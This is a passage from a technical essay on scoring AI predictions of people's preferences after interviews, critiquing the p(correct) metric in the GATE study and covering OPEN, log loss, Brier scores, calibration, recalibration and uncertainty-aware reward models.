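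The researchers suggest that the drop may be noise, or that people may describe their own rules badly. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Participants who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. In the news task, their average rating of their own coverage, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the test articles.

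The interviews' advantage was less clear at the end of the five minutes, when GATE's p(correct) was still generally higher, but not always significantly. Li and colleagues conclude that predictions improve quickly during an interview and then level off, so more questions may not be worth the user's time.

An interview's score could also rise because the interview influenced the participant. For instance, questions about health might make people more willing to read about health. To check this, the researchers compared the share of participants who said yes to each held-out question after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. They found no such effect.

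They also replaced the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. The simulated results broadly matched the human ones on the news and email tasks, but not on the morality task.

### The case for p(correct) over accuracy

In the 2023 version of the paper, Li and colleagues preferred p(correct) to accuracy because "guessing the user's preferences may not always be possible" and it is useful to model that uncertainty. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 rewords this explanation and calls p(correct) the more informative measure.

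They also had a practical reason. When they asked GPT-4 for a plain yes or no in pilot experiments, it sometimes gave the same answer to every question. They suspected that its implicit threshold for saying yes was too high or too low. Accuracy is nearly useless when this happens. If GPT-4 says yes to all 16 articles both before and after the interview, its accuracy both times is the share of articles the participant liked, so the score cannot reflect anything it learned. The researchers also could not read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model, because OpenAI's interface did not provide them for GPT-4 at the time.

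These are good reasons to ask for probabilities, but they don't favour p(correct) over other ways of scoring them. The researchers could have computed a proper score, such as log loss or the Brier score, from the probabilities GPT-4 stated for every question. The pilot result doesn't rule out accuracy either, since an evaluator can compute it from stated probabilities and move the threshold if 50% works poorly.

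### A worthless interview that scores well

Suppose Marta would say yes to 70% of the test articles. Before the interview, the predictor gives every article a 60% chance of a yes. The interview gives the predictor no information about which articles she likes, but the long, friendly transcript raises its estimate to 95% for every article.

| Score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(correct) | 0.54 | 0.68 | better |
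| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | none |
| Log loss | 0.63 | 0.93 | worse |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.27 | worse |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

This interview looks successful when scored by p(correct). The area under the curve exaggerates that apparent success because it weights early gains in confidence most heavily. If the whole increase of 0.14 happens in the first minute, the area is 0.63, more than twice that of the quick interview in the earlier example.

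A good interview can also lower p(correct). If the predictor starts at 95% and the interview brings it down to the correct 70%, p(correct) falls from 0.68 to 0.58, while log loss improves from 0.93 to 0.61. A fall in p(correct), like the one after the written paragraphs in the email task, could therefore mean either that GPT-4 had learned something false or that it had become less overconfident.

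The example shows what can happen under this metric, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 became overconfident in the GATE interviews. If its probabilities were well calibrated both before and after the interviews, p(correct) and the expected Brier score would rank the methods in the same order. It is unclear whether they were, and Li and colleagues mention possible miscalibration when discussing the pilot and explaining their AUROC results.

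Rescoring the data with log loss or the Brier score would settle the question. The ICLR version adds final p(correct) and results with two other language models, but it reports neither score, and no other group appears to have published either one for the GATE participants. The Brier score would be easier to start with, because the prompt allowed probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which can make log loss infinite.

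### The AUROC results

The best available check is AUROC, which Li and colleagues reported in an appendix. A uniform rise in confidence cannot improve it, so it stays at 0.50 in the example above.

The interviews still improved on having no information and did about as well as the other methods or better. But the gains were smaller, particularly for open-ended questions, and varied much more, which made statistical significance harder to establish. The interviews probably gave GPT-4 some information about which articles, situations and addresses each participant would accept, but the size of the benefit and the advantage of open-ended questions are less certain than the p(correct) results suggest.

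The researchers attribute the weaker results to miscalibration, which they say makes it hard for a language model to give probabilities that work with the same threshold on every question. This is only partly convincing, because miscalibration that leaves the order unchanged doesn't affect AUROC. The explanation works if GPT-4's scale shifts from question to question, so that it gives 0.6 to an article Marta would certainly read and 0.7 to one she would probably skip. But then GPT-4 has ranked the articles in the wrong order, and its AUROC should be lower.

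Two other explanations also fit the results. Some of the gain in p(correct) may have come from probabilities moving towards 0 and 1 without any improvement in their order, as in the worthless interview. Or GPT-4 may have learned how often each participant says yes. If it learns, correctly, that Ben likes nearly everything and raises all his probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9, both log loss and p(correct) improve, but the order of his articles stays the same. Log loss could distinguish these two explanations, but AUROC alone can't.

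Part of the extra noise comes from the small tests. If someone rejects only two of the 16 articles, each of those two is in half of the comparisons, so one badly placed article can change the result by as much as 0.5.

### A benchmark for log loss

In the GATE paper, Li and colleagues measured how much people differed by calculating the entropy of the answers to each question, which is 0 bits when everyone agrees and 1 bit when they split evenly. The average was 0.77 bits, about the same as for a question that 77% of people answer one way and 23% the other. This average would make a log loss easy to interpret.

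This entropy is also the log loss of a base-rate predictor. If 77% of participants say yes to an article, the predictor gives every participant a 77% chance of saying yes, and its average log loss on that article equals the entropy. A log loss of 0.77 bits is about 0.53 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for a predictor that always gives a 50% chance.

A log loss below 0.53 would be strong evidence that an interview had revealed something about the individual. On a given set of answers, the observed frequencies have the lowest log loss of any predictions that are the same for everyone. A predictor can score lower only by giving different people different probabilities that, on the whole, match how they differ. If GPT-4 had a log loss of 0.45 after the interviews, its advantage would be 0.08 per answer. Over 16 articles, it would give a typical participant's full set of answers about 3.6 times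 the probability that the base rates give it.

GATE compared GPT-4's predictions after the interview with its predictions before it, which is an easier test to pass. GPT-4 had not seen the other participants' answers, so its first predictions could be much less accurate than the base rates. In the email task, for example, it might learn from one person's transcript how lenient people generally are about odd-looking addresses. That would improve its predictions for nearly everyone, but it would not be knowledge specific to that person.

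Failing to beat 0.53 would be harder to interpret. GPT-4 might have learned a lot about Marta and still have a log loss above 0.53, because its probabilities were overconfident or its estimates of what most readers like were poor. The figure is also only approximate for any one task, because it is an average over questions from all three tasks, and more than half of the 98 questions are about email addresses. An evaluator would need to calculate the benchmark separately for news, morality and email.

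### OPEN: a Bayesian model behind the questions

An interview's score also depends on the model used to make predictions from the transcript. When Li and colleagues gave their existing transcripts to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, open-ended questions kept their lead in the news task but fell behind in the email task. GPT-4o took participants' slips more literally than GPT-4 had. One person had said, apparently by mistake, that an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, and GPT-4o predicted that they would reject "user@domain.edu". The person accepted it, as GPT-4 had predicted.

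Handa and colleagues built a different kind of predictor, OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), in which GPT-4 handles the language and a statistical model tracks the person's preferences. GPT-4 first lists ten topics that might affect which news articles people read and ranks them by importance. The statistical model then draws many candidate sets of weights for those topics, using a wider range for higher-ranked topics. Each set is a possible description of Marta's preferences.

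Every question asks her to choose between two articles, each covering two of the ten topics. From the 990 possible questions, the system picks the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. If half the candidate sets of weights predict that she will almost certainly choose science and the other half predict politics, her answer is evidence against about half of them. If every candidate gives each option a 50% chance, her answer is just as hard to predict but provides no information about the weights. GPT-4 puts the chosen question into ordinary language and makes up an example article for each option. After she answers, the system counts the candidates that made her answer likely more heavily.

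To predict her choice between two real articles, GPT-4 rates both on the ten topics, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability for each candidate. The system averages these probabilities and predicts that she will choose the article with the higher average.

Handa and colleagues tested predictions on 15 pairs of articles. With pairs, a predictor cannot improve just by learning that someone says yes to most things, as it could in GATE's news task. The researchers measured the gain in accuracy after every answer and took the area under the resulting curve, which they call time-integrated delta accuracy. Like GATE's score, it is higher when accuracy improves sooner, but the sizes of the two scores are not comparable.

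### Crossing questions with predictors

Handa and colleagues combined four ways of asking with two ways of predicting. The table gives the number of participants for each combination they tested.

| Source of the questions | Bayesian predictor | GPT-4 predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model, worded by GPT-4 | 44 | 44 |
| Bayesian model, shown as lists of topic values | 39 | – |
| GPT-4, choices between two articles | 48 | 41 |
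| GPT-4, open-ended questions | – | 39 |

The Bayesian predictor can't use answers to open-ended questions, which is why one cell in the last row is empty.

The first row compares predictors on the same kind of transcript. The Bayesian predictor did better than GPT-4, so GPT-4 was failing to use information in the answers. The first column compares questions with the predictor held constant. The questions chosen for their expected information gain did better than GPT-4's own choices between articles, and much better than the same kind of questions without GPT-4's wording. Participants had to decode the latter from lists of numbers, and one wrote that they had been "thoroughly confused".

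The question types rank differently in the second column, where GPT-4 is the predictor. Open-ended questions far outperformed both kinds of choice between articles, including those picked by the Bayesian model. An evaluator who had tested only with GPT-4 would have concluded that the optimised questions were worse than open-ended ones. Yet Bayesian questions with the Bayesian predictor had the highest score overall, ahead of open-ended questions with GPT-4 as the predictor.

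The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4's prompt included the list of ten topics when it wrote choices for the Bayesian predictor but not when it wrote them for itself. The differences in accuracy are also uncertain. One answer out of 15 changes a participant's accuracy by nearly seven points, and even with 44 participants, chance variation in the answers alone gives an average accuracy of around 60% a standard error of about two points. The published error bars show one standard error, so two averages whose equal-length bars just fail to overlap differ by only 1.4 standard errors of the difference, which is not significant by the usual test.

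Participants' impressions of the questions were a poor substitute for testing predictions on held-out answers. Participants whom GPT-4 asked to choose between articles felt at first that the questions had covered their preferences well, but their ratings dropped sharply after they saw the test, and the predictions were no more accurate. Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten topics by importance, but predictions from those rankings were less accurate than predictions from the weights OPEN had learned. The relative sizes of the weights matter even for accuracy, because real articles mix topics, and a ranking doesn't show whether a strong interest in science outweighs a mild dislike of both politics and business.

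### The probabilities that OPEN did not score

Because OPEN is scored on accuracy, an interview that only makes its predictions more confident can't raise its score. But accuracy also discards most of what the system computes. The Bayesian model produces a probability for every pair of articles, and Handa and colleagues prompted the GPT-4 predictor for a guess and the probability that the guess was correct. In both cases, they used only which article was favoured.

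They present explicit tracking of uncertainty as a main advantage of the Bayesian approach, and their results support using it to choose questions and pick favourites. The results don't show whether its 80% predictions come true more often than its 60% ones, or whether its probabilities are better than GPT-4's.

Accuracy can also fail to reflect real progress. Suppose the predictor gives Marta's preferred article 55% before the interview and 80% afterwards. The prediction counts as correct both times, so accuracy doesn't change, while the log loss on that answer falls from 0.60 to 0.22. With only 15 pairs, detecting the same improvement through accuracy therefore takes more participants. Some studies still use the gain in held-out accuracy as a headline test. *From Weights to Words* (2026), for example, did so with 450 participants for moral dilemmas and 449 for films.

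## Getting probabilities from a predictor and checking their calibration

A Bayesian predictor such as OPEN calculates its probabilities from a formula. With a language model, the evaluator has to choose how to get them. They can ask the model to state a probability, as both interview studies did with GPT-4. They can read the probabilities the model computes for each possible answer, or have it answer the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. These three methods can give different probabilities for the same transcript, so the scores calculated from them can differ too.

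### Asking for a number

The evaluator gives the model Marta's transcript and a held-out pair of articles, and asks for the probability that she picks the first. This takes one call, works with any model that produces text, and lets the model reason before it answers. A reply occasionally contains no usable number, so the evaluator should decide before the study starts how to count such replies. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) counted them as 50%, and they occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 calls.

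The wording of the request can inflate the probability a model gives. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Handa and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for a guess and then for the probability that the guess was right, which could introduce this bias. Asking directly for the probability of the first article may avoid it, because the model doesn't choose an article first.

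A stated probability may also leave out information that affects the model's decisions. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% chance of heart disease but, when asked separately for a diagnosis, diagnoses only the first with it. If patients like the first have the disease more often than patients like the second, the diagnosis contains information that the 30% does not. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

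In all 16 combinations of task and model, the decisions added information about the true diagnosis beyond the stated probability, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error of predicted diagnoses by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% or 6% for the others, and two of those smaller averages were not clearly different from zero. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the discrepancy. An evaluator can run the same check on preferences by asking for a pick in a separate conversation and testing whether adding it to the stated probability improves the prediction.

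Yamin and colleagues also told the models that squared error would determine their score. This changed the probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek about as much as repeating the original question did. It changed Llama's considerably more.

### Reading the option probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the evaluator labels the articles A and B and asks the model for one letter, the probabilities of those letters can serve as the prediction. This needs only one short call to the model.

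The same letter can appear as more than one token, for example with and without a space in front. Suppose the model gives the two versions of A probabilities of 0.52 and 0.10, the two versions of B 0.20 and 0.06, and all other tokens a combined 0.12. The evaluator adds the probabilities for each letter, getting 0.62 for A and 0.26 for B, then divides each sum by their total of 0.88 so that the two sum to one. The prediction for A is 0.62 / 0.88, or about 0.70.

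The total is worth keeping because a low total means the model was likely to write something other than A or B. For analyses that needed the full distribution, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excluded cases where the probabilities of the valid answers added up to less than 0.90. Numerical answers need more care because some models write "23" as "2" followed by "3". The paper multiplied the probability of the first digit by that of the second given the first, and counted "2" as a complete answer only if the text ended there.

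Some companies don't provide these probabilities, and others limit how many they provide. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), Google's Gemini did not offer them at the time, and ChatGPT gave them for only the five most probable tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports a limit of 20 tokens for OpenAI and DeepSeek. Either limit is normally enough for a choice between two articles, but not for a long list of options.

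The method also works badly after the model has reasoned in writing. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the next token is almost certain, even if another run would have concluded the opposite. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had GPT-4o choose the better of two texts. On one benchmark, the average standard deviation of its judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* used option probabilities only for models that don't reason first, and asked reasoning models for a number.

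A language model's answers can depend on how the options are labeled. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) used language models to rate people on a depression questionnaire from their interviews. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people rated above the screening threshold by a median of 21 percentage points. For pairs of articles, the evaluator can ask twice with the order swapped and average the results, whichever method supplies the probabilities.

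### Sampling repeated answers

The evaluator can also ask the model to choose 30 times, with some randomness in its output, and use the share of answers that favour the first article as the probability. This works without access to token probabilities, and the model can reason separately before each answer. But it's expensive, because a study with 40 participants and 15 pairs each would need 18,000 calls instead of 600.

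Small samples give coarse probabilities. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) used four choices per prompt and added one half to the count for each option, to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1. Four identical choices then give 4.5 / 5, or 0.9. The four choices were identical on 73% to 79% of prompts, so all of those prompts got 0.9 or 0.1, however strong the preference. Under this rule, it takes 49 identical choices to reach 0.99.

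Even with larger samples, the variation measures how randomly the model answers, and a model can give the same answer every time even when it has almost no information about Marta. Arcanjo and colleagues concluded that the spread of repeated estimates reflected this randomness and not uncertainty about the user. The ranges the model stated were little better and had to be widened about 16-fold.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine models state probabilities for choices of airports, restaurants and products. Each model's favourites settled quickly as the researchers repeated the prompt, but the models agreed little with one another. Among Llama models, changing the model size altered the probabilities more than changing the prompt did.

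### Comparing the three methods

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods for autoraters, language models that judge which of two responses is better. The test had 1,000 pairs, each with ten votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so it measures agreement with another model, not with people. The table gives the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the share of votes, where lower is better.

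| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Stated number after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 30 sampled answers | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Option probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |

Stating a number after reasoning worked best for both models, while sampling did worse and used many times more compute. Other evidence is mixed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated probabilities because earlier research had found them closer to human opinion, while option probabilities were too concentrated on a few answers. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* cites a study of health questions in which option probabilities did better, especially for smaller models. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared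 five ways of extracting answers from four older models and found that none was consistently best.

The evaluator should therefore compare the three methods with a proper score in a pilot, using people who won't be in the main study, and then use only one of them. Trying all three on the final data and reporting the best would exaggerate how well the predictor works.

### Probabilities of zero

Stated numbers and sampled shares can both be exactly 0 or 1, so a single wrong answer can make the average log loss infinite. Instead of capping the probabilities, the evaluator can mix in a small amount of the uniform distribution:

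adjusted p = (1 − ε) × p + ε / J

J is the number of options and ε is the amount mixed in. The adjusted probabilities still sum to one and keep their order. Arcanjo and colleagues used ε = 0.001 when a language model predicted choices directly. With two options, this raises a probability of 0 to 0.0005, so the penalty is 7.6 instead of infinity.

The evaluator must fix ε before seeing any results, because the choice of ε can change which predictor scores better. Suppose two predictors each get 49 of 50 pairs right. One always assigns 100% to the option it predicts, and the other always assigns 95%.

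| Amount mixed in (ε) | Log loss of the 100% predictor | Log loss of the 95% predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.153 | 0.110 |
| 0.04 | 0.098 | 0.123 |

The 95% predictor scores better with the smaller amount, and the 100% predictor with the larger one, because the larger adjustment turns its 100% into 98%, the share it got right. A large ε also weakens the incentive to report honest probabilities. If ε is 0.04, a predictor whose estimate is 90% should report 91.7%, so that the adjustment brings it back to 90%. If ε is 0.001, the best report is 90.04%, which is too close to 90% to matter. The same ε should apply to every predictor in the comparison.

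### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To check calibration, the evaluator groups predictions with similar probabilities and compares each group's average with how often the answer was yes. Suppose a predictor makes 100 predictions about whether people will want to read an article:

| Stated probability of yes | Answers | Yes answers | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.7 |
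| 0.2 | 50 | 15 | 0.3 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 is below the diagonal and the point for 0.2 is above it. Both observed frequencies are closer to 0.5 than the stated probabilities, as they would be for an overconfident predictor. The gap at 0.9 is too large to be chance, because it would be nearly five standard errors if 0.9 were right and the answers were independent. The gap at 0.2 is less than two standard errors.

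Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the diagram in one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.15. This result depends on the grouping. If all 100 predictions went into one group, the average stated probability would be 0.55, the observed frequency would be 0.5, and the ECE would fall to 0.05. Using too many groups inflates the ECE, because small groups have large gaps by chance. A perfectly calibrated predictor with 100 answers spread evenly over ten groups would have an expected ECE of about 0.10.

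Evaluators commonly use ten equal-width groups, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) does. With only ten or fifteen answers per person, they have to pool answers from different people to fill the groups. Pooling can hide errors that cancel out. If a predictor gives everyone a 70% chance of saying yes, but half the people say yes 90% of the time and the other half 50%, the predictor looks perfectly calibrated in the pooled diagram.

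ECE also can't replace a proper score, because a predictor that always said 50% would have an ECE of zero here.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that separate calibration from knowledge:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency of yes, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. It is high when the predictor separates likely yeses from likely noes. Uncertainty is the overall frequency of yes times the overall frequency of no, so it depends only on the answers. The formula is exact when all predictions in a group are the same.

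In the example, half of all answers are yes, so the parts are:

- reliability: 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.025
- resolution: 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04
- uncertainty: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The Brier score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.235. If the predictor had stated 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, reliability would be zero and the score would be 0.21. Lowering the score further would require better information about which articles each person wants.

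*Scalable Delphi* (2026) applied the decomposition to language-model forecasts of success on cybersecurity tasks. The result for GPT-5.1 was 0.006 − 0.040 + 0.163 = 0.129. Perfect recalibration would have removed only the first term, improving the score to 0.123.

### Overconfidence in predictions about individuals

Predictions about individuals can be much further off. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested how well language models predict users' next likes in a Luxembourgish case study. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 53.6% of the time, while a simple baseline that used each user's past frequencies was right 59.0%. When the model was wrong, it gave its pick an average probability of 72%. Its Brier score was 0.294, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, and its ECE was 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the baseline.

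A smaller model in the same study, Ministral 3 3B, had an accuracy of 49.1% but an AUROC of 0.61, higher than the baseline's 0.55. Its probabilities were somewhat useful for ranking the answers, even though its yes-or-no predictions were no better than guesses.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of general tasks, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tests and were underconfident on easy ones. Predicting which of two articles Marta will choose is hard when she likes them about equally, so a model is likely to be overconfident there. Handling uncertainty better can improve calibration without making the best guess much more accurate. *AI YOU Town* (2026) combined a language model with Bayesian updating to predict personality traits from people's writing. On one dataset,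 the average error with GPT-5.4 fell only from 0.268 to 0.265, while the differences in calibration were larger and more consistent.

### Recalibration on other people's answers

If outcomes that a predictor gave a 90% probability have happened 70% of the time, the evaluator can replace its 90% predictions with 70%. In the 100-answer example, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.2 with 0.3 lowers the log loss from 0.702, which is worse than always predicting 50%, to 0.611. Accuracy stays at 70% because each new probability favours the same answer as the one it replaces.

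But that example used the same answers to find and test the correction, which makes the result look too good. In a real study, the evaluator should learn the correction from other participants and apply it unchanged to the predictions for Marta. To use everyone's data, they can divide the participants into five groups and correct the predictions for each group with a rule fitted on the other four.

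Temperature scaling, a common rule, divides the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a number T that minimizes log loss on the fitting data. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50% but none crosses it. For example, a T of 5.4 turns 99% into 70%. In *Judging with Confidence*, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Gemma's option probabilities from 0.129 to 0.083 and left agreement with the majority vote at 80.7%.

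Correcting a predictor that leans towards one answer, as GPT-4 did in the GATE pilots, can change its accuracy, because the correction has to move the threshold between yes and no. Lin shows how large this effect can be, using 880 readers of the same 189 interviews, made by combining 11 models with different prompts and scoring rules. Two models ranked participants almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but the first would place 24% of people above the screening threshold and the second 80%. Resetting the thresholds with questionnaire results from 40 participants raised accuracy on the others from 61% to 75% and cut the chance that two readers disagreed about a person from 40% to 20%.

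Since the interviews were identical, those differences came entirely from the readers, which makes recalibration useful for judging an interview. If recalibration greatly improves the proper scores, the interview contained useful information that the predictor was converting into poor probabilities. In the earlier example, a worthless interview raised every prediction from 60% to 95%. A correction fitted on similar people would change both figures to about 70%, and the apparent gain in p(correct) would disappear.

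If resolution is still close to zero after recalibration, the interview may have revealed little, or the predictor may have failed to use what it revealed. Giving the same transcripts to a second predictor can help distinguish these two cases.

A correction may not work in a new setting. Lin took the readers' average errors from the first study and subtracted them in 86 new interviews. The median estimated share of people above the threshold fell from 51% to 23%, below the true 34%. The evaluator should therefore refit the correction whenever the model, the prompt or the type of interview changes.

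### Training with a proper score as the reward

Instead of correcting probabilities afterwards, researchers can train a model to state better ones. In *Judging with Confidence*, the model read two responses, stated the probability p that the second was better, and received a reward based on a single vote y, coded 1 or 0:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so the model's best strategy is to state the share of voters who would prefer the second response, even though it sees only one vote per pair. A reward based on p(correct) would push the model towards probabilities of 0 and 1. Replies without a readable probability received zero reward. A second version used a logarithmic reward and limited probabilities to the range 0.001 to 0.999.

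The researchers trained on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. For comparison, they also trained models to reproduce the vote shares for 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, which required the same number of votes. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Squared gap from vote shares | Agreement with majority | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities, untrained | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 |
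| Trained on vote shares | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 |
| Trained with Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 |
| Trained with log reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 |

Temperature scaling achieved a slightly lower ECE than the Brier reward with far less compute, but only training improved agreement. The researchers suggest that the log reward did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable. Training with the Brier reward also made the models less sensitive to the order of the responses. The share of pairs in which Qwen-2.5-7B's stated probabilities favoured the same response after a swap rose from 50% to 90%.

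Some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences, since Gemini supplied the votes for both training and testing. On a separate test with three human experts per pair, the Gemma model trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. That comparison did not include untrained Gemma or check whether the probabilities were calibrated to human votes. The model was also trained to predict the share of a population that prefers each response. To predict Marta's own choices, a model would need training examples that pair one person's transcript with that person's later answers.

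## Modelling what remains unknown about the person

Recalibration applies one rule to all of a predictor's probabilities. It doesn't adjust for the predictor having a lot of information about Marta's views on science and almost none about her views on cycling. A predictor can account for that difference by using many possible versions of her preferences instead of one best guess. Proper scores reward this, and the range of possibilities also shows which questions are still worth asking.

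### Averaging over possible preferences

Suppose the best estimate of the utility gap between two articles is 2, in favour of the first. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, that the person prefers the first article. But that calculation treats the estimate as exact, and after a five-minute interview the true gap could easily be 0 or 4. A gap of 4 would raise the probability only to 0.98, while a gap of 0 would lower it to 0.5. If the three gaps are equally likely, the average probability is 0.79, so accounting for uncertainty about the gap moves the prediction towards 50%.

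The posterior predictive probability is an average of this kind over all the preferences still considered possible:

P(a chosen over b) = sum over w of P(w, given the answers so far) × P(a chosen over b, given w)

Here w is one candidate set of weights for Marta. If the gap has a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the average is about 0.78. No exact formula exists for this case, but a predictor can draw many candidates at random and average their probabilities, as OPEN does. It can also use an approximation that David MacKay published in 1992:

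P(a chosen over b) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + π × s² / 8)))

The gap has mean m and standard deviation s. When both are 2, the formula divides m by 1.60 and gives 0.777, while the exact average is 0.775. Temperature scaling also divides the log odds, but by the same number for every prediction. This formula's divisor is close to 1 when the predictor has a lot of information about a pair and larger when it has little.

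If the predictor's uncertainty is justified, people will choose the first article in about 78% of such pairs. The table shows the expected scores.

| Prediction | Accuracy | p(correct) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88, from the best guess alone | 78% | 0.71 | 0.577 | 0.185 |
| 0.78, from averaging | 78% | 0.65 | 0.533 | 0.174 |

As in earlier examples, the two predictions have the same accuracy, but the overconfident one scores better on p(correct), while the averaged one scores better on log loss and the Brier score.

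With two options, averaging over the uncertainty leaves the favourite unchanged if the uncertainty is symmetric around the best guess. With three or more, averaging can change the favourite even when the uncertainty is symmetric. Suppose the predictor has no uncertainty about Marta's utilities for a science article (1.0) and a politics article (0.8). Her interview didn't cover cycling, so the predictor gives equal probability to utilities of 3.7 and −2.3 for a cycling article, which average 0.7.

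| Article | Best guess alone | If she likes cycling | If she dislikes it | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Politics | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Cycling | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Averaging ranks cycling first, although the best guess ranks it last. If Marta likes cycling, she will almost certainly choose that article; otherwise, she will sometimes choose science and sometimes politics. Averaging also raises accuracy here, from 30% to 46%.

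### Reward models that represent uncertainty about a user

A reward model scores an AI system's responses by how much people would prefer them, and developers use it to train the system or to select its best response. Most reward models score a response the same way for every user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents one that keeps a probability distribution over each user's preferences.

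Their model, VRF, uses a few of the user's past choices between pairs of responses to estimate the user's preferences and how uncertain that estimate is. It compares the result with a small set of preference styles it learned from all users, such as conciseness or formality, and gives the user a weight on each style. For a new pair of responses, VRF calculates a utility gap for each style, then puts the weighted mean and variance of these gaps into MacKay's formula.

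Lee and colleagues compared VRF with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on simulated users with very diverse tastes (PersonalLLM), real people's conversations with AI systems (PRISM), and judgements of summaries (TL;DR). They ran the TL;DR comparison twice, once with 100 training examples per user and once with 150.

| Dataset | Log loss, ordinary model | Log loss, VRF | ECE, ordinary model | ECE, VRF |
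|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 0.258 | 0.175 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| PRISM | 0.686 | 0.635 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| TL;DR, 100 examples | 0.757 | 0.686 | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| TL;DR, 150 examples | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.116 | 0.122 |

VRF had the lower log loss and Brier score in all four tests, and the lower calibration error in three. But on TL;DR with 150 examples, its probabilities were still so extreme that its log loss was worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%, even though it picked the preferred summary more than 60% of the time.

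The comparison doesn't show how much the averaging helped, because the ordinary model isn't personalised and some or all of the gain could come from personalisation. When the researchers trained VRF without the variance term, its accuracy on PersonalLLM fell from 95.3% to 92.6%, but they did not report log loss or calibration for that version.

VRF's uncertainty measure also combines a lack of data about a user with variation in the user's own preferences. One PRISM user had made only three choices, all in the same style, and had an uncertainty of 0.75. Another had made ten choices spread over five styles and had an uncertainty of 0.56. A few more questions would probably settle what the first user likes. The second may like different styles on different occasions, in which case more questions would help much less.

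### Ignorance of the person and response noise

Marta's news app offers two users, Nina and Oskar, a series of opinion columns. Nina is new. People like her fall into two equally common types: one says yes to 90% of columns and the other to 10%. Oskar has used the app for years and says yes to half of the columns, with no pattern that anyone can find.

The right prediction for the first column is 0.5 for both Nina and Oskar. Nina's is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, and Oskar's is how often he says yes.

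Now suppose both say yes. Nina's answer was nine times as likely from the first type as from the second, so the probability that she belongs to the first type rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that she says yes to the next column is:

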